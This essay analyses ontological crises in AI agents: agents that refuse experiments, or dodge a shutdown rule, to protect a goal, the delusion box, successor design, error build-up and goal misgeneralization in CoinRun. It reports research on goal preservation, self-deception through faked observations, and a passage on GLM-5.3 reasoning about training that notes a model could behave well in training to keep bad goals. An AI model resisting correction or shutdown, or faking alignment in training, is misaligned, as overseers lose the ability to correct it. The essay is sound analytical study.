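Suppose an agent considers two models of the world, A and B, equally likely. A free experiment would show which is true. If the experiment shows that B is true, the agent will adopt a new goal along with that model. The table gives the value of each option according to the agent's *present* goal.

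| Option | If A is true | If B is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without the experiment | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Run the experiment and keep the goal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Run the experiment and change the goal under B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If its goal would stay fixed, the agent should run the experiment, by Good's theorem. But if it expects its goal to change under B, it should refuse, because it judges the experiment by its present goal, even if it might later consider itself very successful by the new one. If the goal changes under B only with probability q, the experiment is worth 0.7 − 0.2q, and the agent refuses when q is above 1/2.

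Economists have studied a similar problem in people. In a model from *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a person gathers information first and decides later, and their preferences may change in between. Someone who foresees this avoids learning about one feature of the options altogether if

√p × (c − 1) ≥ 1

where p is the probability of the change and c reflects its size. If c is 3, a probability of 1/4 is enough. If c is 1.5, even a certain change isn't.

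The paper also asks which preferences should be used to judge how well the person does. The old preferences seem right if the person has given in to temptation, and the new ones if their circumstances have changed, for example through illness or parenthood. An ontological crisis might resemble either case. But an agent that maximises expected utility treats both cases the same way, because it judges every option by its current goal.

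Refusing may not be the agent's best option, however. Ahmed and Salow conclude that looking is rational only when it is a way to make your action depend on the answer to a question. The agent could do that without learning the answer. Before the experiment, it could write instructions for what to do under A and under B, and give them to a simple machine that reads the result and has no goal to change. This would be worth 0.7, but it works only if the agent can already tell which action best serves its present goal under B.

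### What the agent would have to know already

That requirement is also a problem for the original argument. The 0.5 and the 0.1 are values that the present goal assigns to outcomes in a world described by B. If the goal can supply them, it already applies to the new model, and part of the crisis is gone. The agent doesn't need a new goal, although something else might still change its goal, such as a badly written routine that replaces it whenever the model changes. In Tegmark's brain implant example, you could easily judge the murder of your loved ones, so you could refuse the implant without any confusion about your values.

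If the present goal has no values for outcomes under B, the agent has no basis for refusing. It cannot complete the sum 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × U, because U is missing. It also cannot calculate the value of acting without the experiment, since B may be true either way. An agent that has never thought of B doesn't notice the danger and treats the experiment as an ordinary one.

The soul-saving agent can evaluate both possibilities, because it values a world without souls at 0. If souls don't exist, changing its goal loses nothing by its present standard. But if preaching is the only way it can save souls, it should preach regardless of what the experiments find. It therefore has nothing to gain from them, and even a small risk is enough to make it refuse.

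A shutdown rule creates such a risk. In the earlier example, the designers told the agent to stop when the probability that souls exist fell below one in a thousand, which happened after the fourth experiment. At that point the agent still expected preaching to save about nine million souls. An agent that foresaw this would not run the fourth experiment. Designers who rely on such a rule should therefore have someone else run the experiments.

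Some goals cover the new model only partly. The coin robot's goal cannot score arrangements of particles. But suppose the robot has watched an identical robot receive the particle model and the nearest-match rule, then fill its tray with bottle caps. In the household model, that tray contains no coins. The robot can therefore refuse the upgrade without knowing anything about particles, because it only needs to use its household model to predict what it would do afterwards.

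The same reasoning could make the robot refuse an upgrade that would correct a mistake. If the household model lists chocolate coins in gold foil as coins, a robot that has learned to leave them on the table will look like a failure.

A goal with several terms can also give partial guidance. If the soul-saving agent also values curing people and expects its new goal to ignore illness, it can refuse the experiment for that reason, even if it doesn't know how to compare the rest.

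Or the goal may score new outcomes only roughly. Suppose the agent is sure about the 0.6 for acting now, but can only value its later behaviour under B at somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The experiment is then worth between 0.5 and 0.7. An agent that goes by the lowest figure refuses it, and one that goes by the highest accepts. Good's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show this for the plausible existing decision rules.

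When the new model only splits an old possibility, the agent may have a reason to *seek* the change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. At first they see a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange is much better for both.

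London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this kind of reflection. Suppose a person's best option is worth 0.6, and they expect closer thought to reveal two ways to carry it out, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, though they don't yet know which is which. By thinking first, they can choose the better one instead of accepting the average of 0.6. The theorem requires the present value of an option to equal the average value the person expects to give it later.

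The agent in the table violates this condition, because it expects its later goal to rate actions very differently. London and Mohseni intend their theorem for people who work out more precisely what they already care about, and exclude cases like this one, where an experience transforms preferences. The theorem could apply to a doctor who has just learned about short sleepers, but it would not apply to one who expected the sleep study to corrupt their judgement.

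### Learning less than the evidence allows

An agent can also protect its goal while continuing to do science, by choosing which experiments to run. If it updates by Bayes' rule, it can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because its current probability already equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with. But it can avoid experiments that might lower the probability too far. After three unfavourable results, the soul-saving agent gives souls a probability of about 0.009. Another experiment like those three could lower this below 0.001, at which point the agent would shut down. If no result of an experiment could be more than five times as likely without souls as with them, the probability would fall no lower than about 0.0018, so the agent could safely run that experiment once and then stop.

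Avoiding one experiment can leave an agent permanently ignorant. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. In one of their imaginary environments, a certain action deletes the program for one step, and the environment then restores it. The agent eventually stops trying this action, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

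An agent can also distort its model by favouring theories that keep the goal's terms. Suppose the coin robot makes every theory that contains coins a million times more probable. Six experimental results, each ten times as likely under particle physics as under a theory with coins, would cancel the bias. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, no evidence would cancel the bias between them, but it wouldn't make the robot's predictions any worse. The bias does real damage if the agent gives rival theories a probability of zero, like the diamond machine that had to explain quantum experiments with an enormous classical computer.

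An agent could also use new physics only as a calculating tool, as Wei Dai thought people do. The coin robot could use particle physics to predict whether a magnet will pick up a coin, and still count coins in the household model. Dai called this clever because it lets people benefit from physics without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. It also doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. But Dai doubted it would still work in a future where a person might have a vast number of copies or merge with other minds, because the everyday model treats each person as a separate, basic thing.

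### The delusion box

A more drastic method is to falsify the evidence. Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can replace any observation with another. The agent writes the program that controls the box. They consider four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Gives itself the maximum reward at every step |
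| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success | Shows itself the shortest series of such observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent starts using the box no later than when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward, from 0 to 1, that it expects to earn honestly. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

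Goals about an agent's own observations don't need translating into a new model, so none of the three agents that use the box is protecting its goal from one. But the box illustrates de Blanc's objection to such goals, that the agent may manipulate the source of its reward.

An agent would gain nothing by faking an observation if its utility function, like Hibbard's, were defined over its model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach, but notes that the model has to be accurate. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The agent has to run experiments to make its model accurate, and those experiments can cause an ontological crisis, which goals about observations avoid.

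An agent that cares about the world might still use the box to hide a result from itself. Suppose the agent in the table can't prevent the experiment but can decide what it will see. It could program the box to always show "A" and then forget having done so, in which case it would do what is best under A even when B was true. Or it could make the box show a blank and do what is best when A and B are equally likely, which is worth 0.6. By the agent's present goal, always showing "A" can't be better than showing a blank, because under either option the agent takes the same action whether A or B is true, and no single action is worth more than 0.6.

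Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Such an agent would have little reason to avoid a discovery unless the discovery might stop it from learning more. But it does not value coins or diamonds, so it would not be much use to someone who wanted a machine to collect them.

### Whether a scientist must tolerate changes of value

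Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that an AI able to do pioneering science couldn't keep a rigid goal. The argument starts with people, who Gillis thinks don't have one uniform utility function. Someone making coffee in the morning has somewhat different values from the same person going for a walk in the evening, and people also carry the perspectives of others. When a discovery upsets a person's picture of the world, these different versions of the person each work on the problem. Some cope better than others, the results merge, and the person carries on with slightly different values.

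If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, then any mind that can do science must be open to changes in its values. An AI would need to do pioneering science to become powerful very quickly. Gillis therefore thinks we can broadly rule out the standard example of a dangerous AI, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An AI rigid enough to keep wanting paperclips couldn't understand people properly or exploit unexpected discoveries, and people could notice it and destroy it. Gillis admits that this may be little comfort, since an AI could drift to a different goal and then destroy everything.

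The argument is weakest in its assumption that the experiment would change the goal. Some goals survive a change in the agent's theory of physics. The goal of the theoretical agent AIXI does, and the temperature agent could go on valuing warmth while it revised its beliefs about atoms. Paperclips seem just as easy to keep track of, since physicists can still recognise one and a machine that used physics as a calculating tool could go on counting them.

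Protein folding, one of Gillis's examples of pioneering science, has turned out not to need an open-minded agent. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from known structures and has no values that could drift. A defender of Gillis could answer that predicting protein shapes didn't require a new picture of the world, but that understanding human minds might.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If an agent's goal refers to something that new science might eliminate or make ambiguous, and the agent has no good way to translate it, then protecting the goal limits what the agent can achieve. The agent in the table gets 0.6, when it could have had 0.7 with a goal that survived the experiment. But 0.6 is still a lot better than nothing, and an agent that refused a few experiments could use everything people had already discovered, which might be enough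 to make it dangerous.

Gillis's account of people explains how they keep functioning, which is different from keeping their values. A coin robot designed this way might recover from the prank but collect buttons from then on.

### A model that considers its own training

The nearest evidence from current AI systems comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, by Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. While reading transcripts of routine tests, the researchers noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took such effects into account when deciding how to act. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests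 didn't mention training or future models.

Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve those goals, by behaving well during training and pursuing them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning from the model's elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward.

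An agent has to make this kind of prediction, that something will change how it acts later, before it can refuse an experiment to protect its goal. But the change that GLM-5.3 considered would come from training, not from a discovery about the world that left its goal referring to nothing. The model could describe the good and bad behaviour in terms it already had, much like a person deciding whether to accept Tegmark's implant. The transcripts therefore don't show whether a model would avoid learning something because it might undermine its goal.

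## Designing a successor that understands the world better

An agent can refuse to run an experiment that it expects to damage its goal, but it can't avoid the problem so easily when it builds a more capable successor, because a better model of the world is part of what would make the successor more capable. The agent needs a successor that combines the new model with the old goal.

### Why an agent would pass on its goal

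Bostrom (2012) gives the standard argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, under the name *goal-content integrity*. An agent will probably achieve more of its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason now to stop the goal from changing. It has the same reason to make sure that a successor taking over its work shares the goal. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. The argument covers only final goals, because any sensible agent revises its plans and subgoals as it learns.

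Bostrom allows four exceptions to the expectation that an agent will preserve its goal. An agent may change its goal to win trust, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake and letting others verify this. It may change its goal to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about that goal. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. And storing a goal takes memory, so a coin robot might delete its rule for valuing Roman coins if it will almost certainly never find one.

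In all four cases the agent understands its old goal and can work out what it would give up. Bostrom mentions a new world model only in a footnote, where he cites de Blanc and notes that an agent might rewrite its goal to move it into a new ontology. His main argument depends on the builder being able to tell whether a successor has the same goal.

Suppose the diamond machine, which still models carbon atoms as indivisible 6-tokens, designs a successor that will understand physics much better. An exact copy of the machine's counting rule would be useless to the successor. If the machine allows a different rule, it has to know which rules amount to the same goal. But it can't tell whether a successor that ignores carbon-14 has kept the goal, because its own model doesn't distinguish carbon-14 from other carbon.

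Demski and Garrabrant use the term *robust delegation* for the wider problem of how an agent can create something more intelligent than itself that will reliably pursue its goals. The builder has all the power at first, because it decides what the successor will be like, but the successor is far more capable once it exists. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals stable while learning, since an agent that is part of the world has to treat its future self as another part of that world. They also point out that nobody yet knows what it would mean for such a successor to be on the builder's side, so malice isn't the only worry.

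### Copying the goal and adding a translator

The builder could copy its utility function unchanged into the successor and attach a translator, a program that turns states of the successor's model into states of the builder's model. The successor would predict an outcome in terms of nuclei, the translator would convert it into 6-tokens and bonds, and the old function would count the diamond.

Before relying on the translator, the builder has to check that it describes things correctly. For familiar things, the builder can show the successor a diamond, a lump of graphite and a glass of water, and compare the translator's output with its own description of each. This can reveal mistakes such as recognising only carbon atoms with six neutrons. A translator with that flaw would miss the roughly 1.1% of natural carbon atoms that have seven. It would also leave out their neighbours, which would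 no longer seem to have four carbon atoms around them, so its count of the diamond's atoms would be about 5% too low.

The test can't determine whether to count carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. A mined diamond contains almost none, because any that was there decayed long ago. A translator that counts carbon-14 and one that ignores it would therefore both pass, although they would give different answers for a diamond made entirely of carbon-14.

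The builder also has to supply the translator before the successor has discovered the model to be translated, so in practice it would need to supply a general method for finding translators. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem, and notes that locating atoms in a program that models atomic physics is quite different from locating them in one that models quantum physics. It also raises the question of which kinds of world model allow such a search. A builder that knew the answer could restrict its successor to those models, but the restriction might exclude the true model.

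### Letting the successor infer the goal

Alternatively, the builder could tell the successor to work out the goal from records of what the builder bought, made and threw away. The successor might then recover a purpose that the counting rule expressed badly.

The builder can check this by holding back some of its records and asking the successor to predict the choices in them. But the builder never chose between kinds of carbon, so good predictions of its choices don't show what the successor will do about carbon-14. The records show that the builder used natural carbon without removing the 1.1% with seven neutrons. That might mean it valued both kinds equally, or only that it couldn't tell them apart. If the successor explained its conclusion in terms of neutrons, the builder wouldn't understand.

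Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's task to helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to count as having goals. Its goals may make sense only within a picture of the world that the helper knows is wrong. A helper who asks the right questions may also be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

Things can also go wrong if the builder is still running and the successor is told to satisfy whatever goal the builder has. The successor could change the builder's goal from diamond to graphite, which is easier to make. Demski and Garrabrant describe the human version, in which an AI gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug. One remedy they discuss is to score each plan by the goal the builder has before the plan is carried out. A plan to alter the builder would then score low, because the builder's goal at that point is still to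 make diamond. Another is to get feedback about a situation from outside it, so that a corrupted source of feedback isn't the only evidence about its own reliability.

### Keeping the old agent as judge

The simplest way to score every plan by the builder's present goal is to keep the builder in charge. The successor proposes plans and shows what each would produce, and the builder picks the one that scores highest. The builder has to recognise everything about the result that matters to its goal, but it doesn't have to understand how the successor makes diamond.

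Suppose the successor offers the builder either one tonne of diamond made from coal or three tonnes made from nitrogen, which the successor turns into carbon-14 by bombarding it with neutrons. The builder's model can't explain the second method, because in that model no atom ever turns into another. But the builder can inspect samples of both, and since it finds 6-tokens bonded to four other 6-tokens in each, it picks the three tonnes.

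Half of any amount of carbon-14 decays back into nitrogen in 5,730 years. An atom counts as diamond only while it and its four neighbours are all carbon, so by then only (1/2)⁵, or one in 32, would still count. Less than 0.1 of the original three tonnes would still be diamond, and the coal diamond would have been ahead since about year 1,800. A builder that wanted its diamond to last has made the wrong choice, although everything the successor showed it was genuine. The successor could have warned the builder about the decay only if it knew that lasting mattered, but the builder's role was to make it unnecessary for the successor to know the goal.

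Demski and Garrabrant describe this difficulty when they say that a helper has to be in some sense bigger than the agent it helps, which makes that agent a poor supervisor. One possible solution they mention is to make the original agent more capable while keeping its values, for instance by running many copies of it that divide a problem between them. Copies of the diamond machine could check far more plans, but they would still need to discover nuclear physics, and they would then face the same problem of translating the goal.

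The builder could also let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes reducing the second agent to an assistant that proves theorems. The first agent then avoids the much harder problem of approving every judgement the second might make. This helps when both agents accept the same assumptions. But a proof in the diamond machine's own terms would start from its theory of matter, which validly implies that carbon never decays.

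Even a judge that understands the successor's physics has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if programs can be of any kind, an automatic check that accepts or rejects every proposed update must sometimes accept one that is no improvement or reject one that is. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. A builder can keep out every bad update by rejecting all updates, but then the program never improves. Moser and colleagues also show that a reliable check is possible with time limits and a finite list of proposals, but it then measures only performance within the time limit.

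### Trusting choices that the builder can't predict

Whichever design it uses, the builder can't check the successor's future decisions one by one. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would be as smart as the successor. The builder has to reason about those decisions in general terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that a builder must approve a design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do.

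An agent can know what a successor will try to achieve without knowing exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves, because they knew it would try to win. Similarly, a driver can plan a route through an unfamiliar city and work out the details later.

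This kind of trust is surprisingly hard to express mathematically. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a safe default action. Another part of the agent suggests alternatives, and the agent takes one only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor that works the same way, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own reliability. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, prevents the agent from justifying even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself.

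Simply assuming that the successor is reliable causes a different problem. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that it can safely wait, because its next version will either press the button or have good reason to believe that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

One partial solution uses a series of proof systems, each strong enough to show that the one before it is reliable. An agent that starts with the eighth system can rewrite itself only seven times, because each rewrite moves it down to the next weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory and prefer another series that never runs out, but it works only for statements that a computer could check up to any given time, such as "the AI never destroys the world".

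In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) base an agent's trust in its later self on probability instead of proof. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self given the chance, and they prove that some agents that maximise expected utility have this property. The result depends on strong assumptions. In the most realistic version, each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and the agent has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

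None of this work shows how the diamond machine could pass its goal to a successor. In the models of Fallenstein and Soares and of Demski and colleagues, the agent evaluates its later self by a utility function that already applies to the outcomes. Deep Blue's programmers had the same advantage, because they and the computer used the same definition of a win. The diamond machine can predict that a competent successor will make a lot of something, but not whether that thing will be diamond.

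### How errors build up

A successor may go on to build its own successor, and any mistakes it has inherited may be passed on with the goal. Suppose the original goal consists of 1,000 judgements about what is better than what, and each generation preserves a random 95% of those that are still intact. If the losses are independent, the share left after ten generations is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 600 judgements survive. After 50 generations only about 77 would. To keep 95% over ten generations, each one would have to preserve about 99.5%.

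Losses may not be independent across generations. If every generation fails on the same awkward cases, such as rare kinds of carbon, the total loss might stay near 5%. But one wrong judgement can lead to others, especially if each successor infers the goal from its predecessor's behaviour and copies mistakes in that behaviour as though they were intended.

Keeping 60% of the judgements may achieve less than 60% of what the first builder wanted. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody uses it as a target. A strong optimiser searches for the plans with the highest scores, and some plans score highly only because of errors in the measure. It may also find plans so unusual that nobody has tested the measure on anything like them, as with the carbon-14 diamond.

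A small average error in a successor's goal can become very large when the successor chooses only among the plans that score best. Suppose its version of the goal overrates ordinary plans by at most 0.05 points on average. If it picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of those plans, it may overrate its choice by as much as 0.05/0.01 = 5 points on average, and if it picks from the best-scoring 0.01%, by as much as 500. These are worst cases, in which all the error falls on the top-scoring plans, but they show how the same faulty goal could be nearly harmless in a weak agent and disastrous in a strong one. Each successor is supposed to be stronger than the last.

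An agent could limit its search by always picking at random from, say, the best 1% of its options. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent a *quantilizer* and note that it has no particular reason to build the same limit into its successor. The safeguard might therefore disappear when successors become powerful enough to make it necessary.

Testing each generation against the one before may not help either. Moser and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten problems. The first program can solve all ten, but it is so slow that it misses the time limit on every one and scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one problem but unable to solve another. Every update passes the test because it raises the score, yet after five updates the score is 5 and the program can solve only five of the ten problems. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer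 time limit. A longer test would also help the diamond machine. In a century, about 1.2% of the carbon-14 would turn into nitrogen, which the machine could detect even if it had no theory to explain it.

Moser and colleagues point out that many AI systems already propose changes to their own code or instructions, which an automatic check then accepts or rejects. In automated research systems such as *The AI Scientist*, a language model comes up with ideas, writes code and runs experiments, and a second model or a fixed set of criteria reviews the results. Moser and colleagues recommend using human judgement from time to time, and their theorems don't apply to a check that consults a person. But a person, like the diamond machine, can also lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with a result that looks good.

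### Changing a goal for advantage

An agent may also give up part of its goal on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop Bostrom's point about winning trust. They expect an agent to change its utility function if the change would better serve its *old* one. This usually requires that the agent cares how other agents treat it, and that those agents can see at least part of its new function.

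Miller and colleagues argue that an agent sometimes can't just keep its old goal and behave as the new one requires, because others respond to the change of goal itself. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything the agent values unless it starts to want something else. In another example, a machine that wants paperclips makes itself hate green ones and lets its future enemies know. They then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

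A series of such changes can still end badly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser working alone expects to make 100 paperclips. It then allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both agree to value the two products equally, at half a point each, to guarantee their cooperation. They now expect to make 150 of each, so the paperclip maximiser is better off by its original goal.

Then they meet a powerful third machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and get rid of paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 50 of each product, worth 50 points to the allies. Surrender would mean 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 200 points, so they surrender. The first machine approved both changes by the goal it had at the time, and its goal is now to get rid of paperclips.

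Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could prevent this by accepting a later change only if it is also an improvement by the standard of its original goal. The first machine would then have refused to surrender, since even war would leave 50 paperclips. But allies have less reason to trust an agent whose old goal can still override its new one.

Miller and colleagues mention ontological crises separately, as another way an agent might abandon a goal. An agent that changes its goal to gain an advantage can use its old utility function to score both keeping the goal and changing it, and it chooses the change because that scores higher. It would have no such reason to change if it were alone or far more powerful than all other agents. The diamond machine's successor, however, would face the problem of carbon-14 even in an empty universe, and it couldn't use the original goal as a safeguard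 without first deciding how that goal applies to neutrons.

The two kinds of change could be hard for an outside observer to tell apart. If counting carbon-14 and ignoring it are equally faithful to the old goal, a successor whose trading partner sells carbon-14 could choose the interpretation that suits the partner without changing anything the original goal had settled.

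## A game agent that runs past the coin, and other failures that look similar

An ontological crisis is only one possible reason why a machine pursues something its designers never wanted. The best-known experiment on a different kind of failure also involves an agent that is meant to collect a coin.

The agent plays CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they didn't see in training. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

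### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent to play a game on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, always at the right end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agent without training it further. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

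When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went after the coin far more often in the test, and a larger share of such levels helped further.

In the original training levels, the coin, the wall and the right end always appeared together, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

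Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program making random rightward moves. They think the agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

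This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. It happens when two goals (here "get the coin" and "move right") call for the same behaviour during training and the agent learns the wrong one. In a new situation, the agent is still skilful but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal, since otherwise the failure might come from a lack of skill. In one of the paper's examples, a language model had seen ten sums with two unknowns each, and had asked for both values before answering. When it was given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?"

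Langosco and colleagues also tried to define the failure mathematically. They compared how probable an agent's path is if the agent is seeking a goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, a path straight to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, while aimless wandering had a probability of 0.07. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires both goal-seeking behaviour and a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally said how low.

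None of this was an ontological crisis. The network was the same before and after the coin moved, so the way it represented the world can't have changed. The designers' goal was also still clear in the new levels.

### How much variety is enough

Two per cent was enough in CoinRun, but the share needed varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, and one in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed about 1%.

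They also prove that a small share of revealing mazes may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop without correcting it.

The alternative is to train the mouse to minimize *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score, in whichever mazes make that gap largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese can lose a whole point in those mazes, so the mistake counts heavily in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available mazes.

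In practice, a program has to find the revealing mazes. The best version worked well even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available outside games. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than standard training on the keys and chests task.

A wrong goal can also be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to reach objects such as a red cross. They then offered the agents every pairing of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that never appeared in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

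Agents kept goals from the first stage of training even when the second stage rewarded something else. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the new feature less. An agent that learned to find a red cross and then a black cross would tend to care about crosses but not much about the color black. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but Brown and Young point out that developers also train today's leading AI systems in several stages.

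It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape over colour, but Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their own maze. Their agent had learned to find a yellow line, and given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

Language models may carry such associations into new tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in a grid world, where it reliably fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door. But keys with no use in the task also influenced its behaviour, perhaps because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

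### Four empty trays

Suppose the coin robot learns its job by training, and one evening its owner finds no coins in the tray. There are at least four possible causes.

The robot may have trained in houses where people always dropped their change by the front door. In this house the coins are on a low table, and the robot shows goal misgeneralization by driving past them and waiting at the door.

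Or the owner may have judged the robot by the weight of its tray, and the robot plans to make that weight as high as possible. Three coins from the living room weigh 15 grams, but gravel from a plant pot weighs two kilograms, so the robot fills the tray with gravel. This is a *Goodhart effect*, an instance of Goodhart's law, because maximizing the weight has broken its link to the coins. If the robot could have reached only the living room, it would have brought back the coins, and weight would have seemed like a good measure.

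*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a real case from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A learned measure of progress gave points for reaching the top rung because good outcomes usually followed, and the agent stayed there indefinitely, collecting points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical case for written answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a learned measure of quality rewards length, and optimizing for that measure then produces longer answers that are no better.

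The third possibility is that the owner sent the robot out at night after training it only in daylight. Its goal is still to collect coins, but it can't recognize them in the dark images from its camera. *Distribution shift* means that the inputs or their frequencies differ from those in training. In slides about their CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues show that changing the contrast of the picture can make the agent fail this way.

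A distribution shift doesn't have to cause a failure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. If the wind reading stops being reliable, a capable AI will estimate the wind from the other readings. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent can plan for such changes by assigning probabilities to the ways its surroundings might have shifted. The agent describes every possibility with the same variables, so it can handle the shift by updating its beliefs in the ordinary way.

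Finally, someone may have given the robot the particle model. Only this case is an ontological crisis. The house, the coins and the camera images are the same as yesterday, but the robot now describes the world in different terms, and those terms include no coins for its goal to count.

The owner could identify the failure by changing one thing at a time. Putting coins by the front door would get the robot that waits there working again. A lamp would help the robot in the dark, and a device that counted coins instead of weighing them would stop another from using gravel. None of these changes would help the robot with the particle model.

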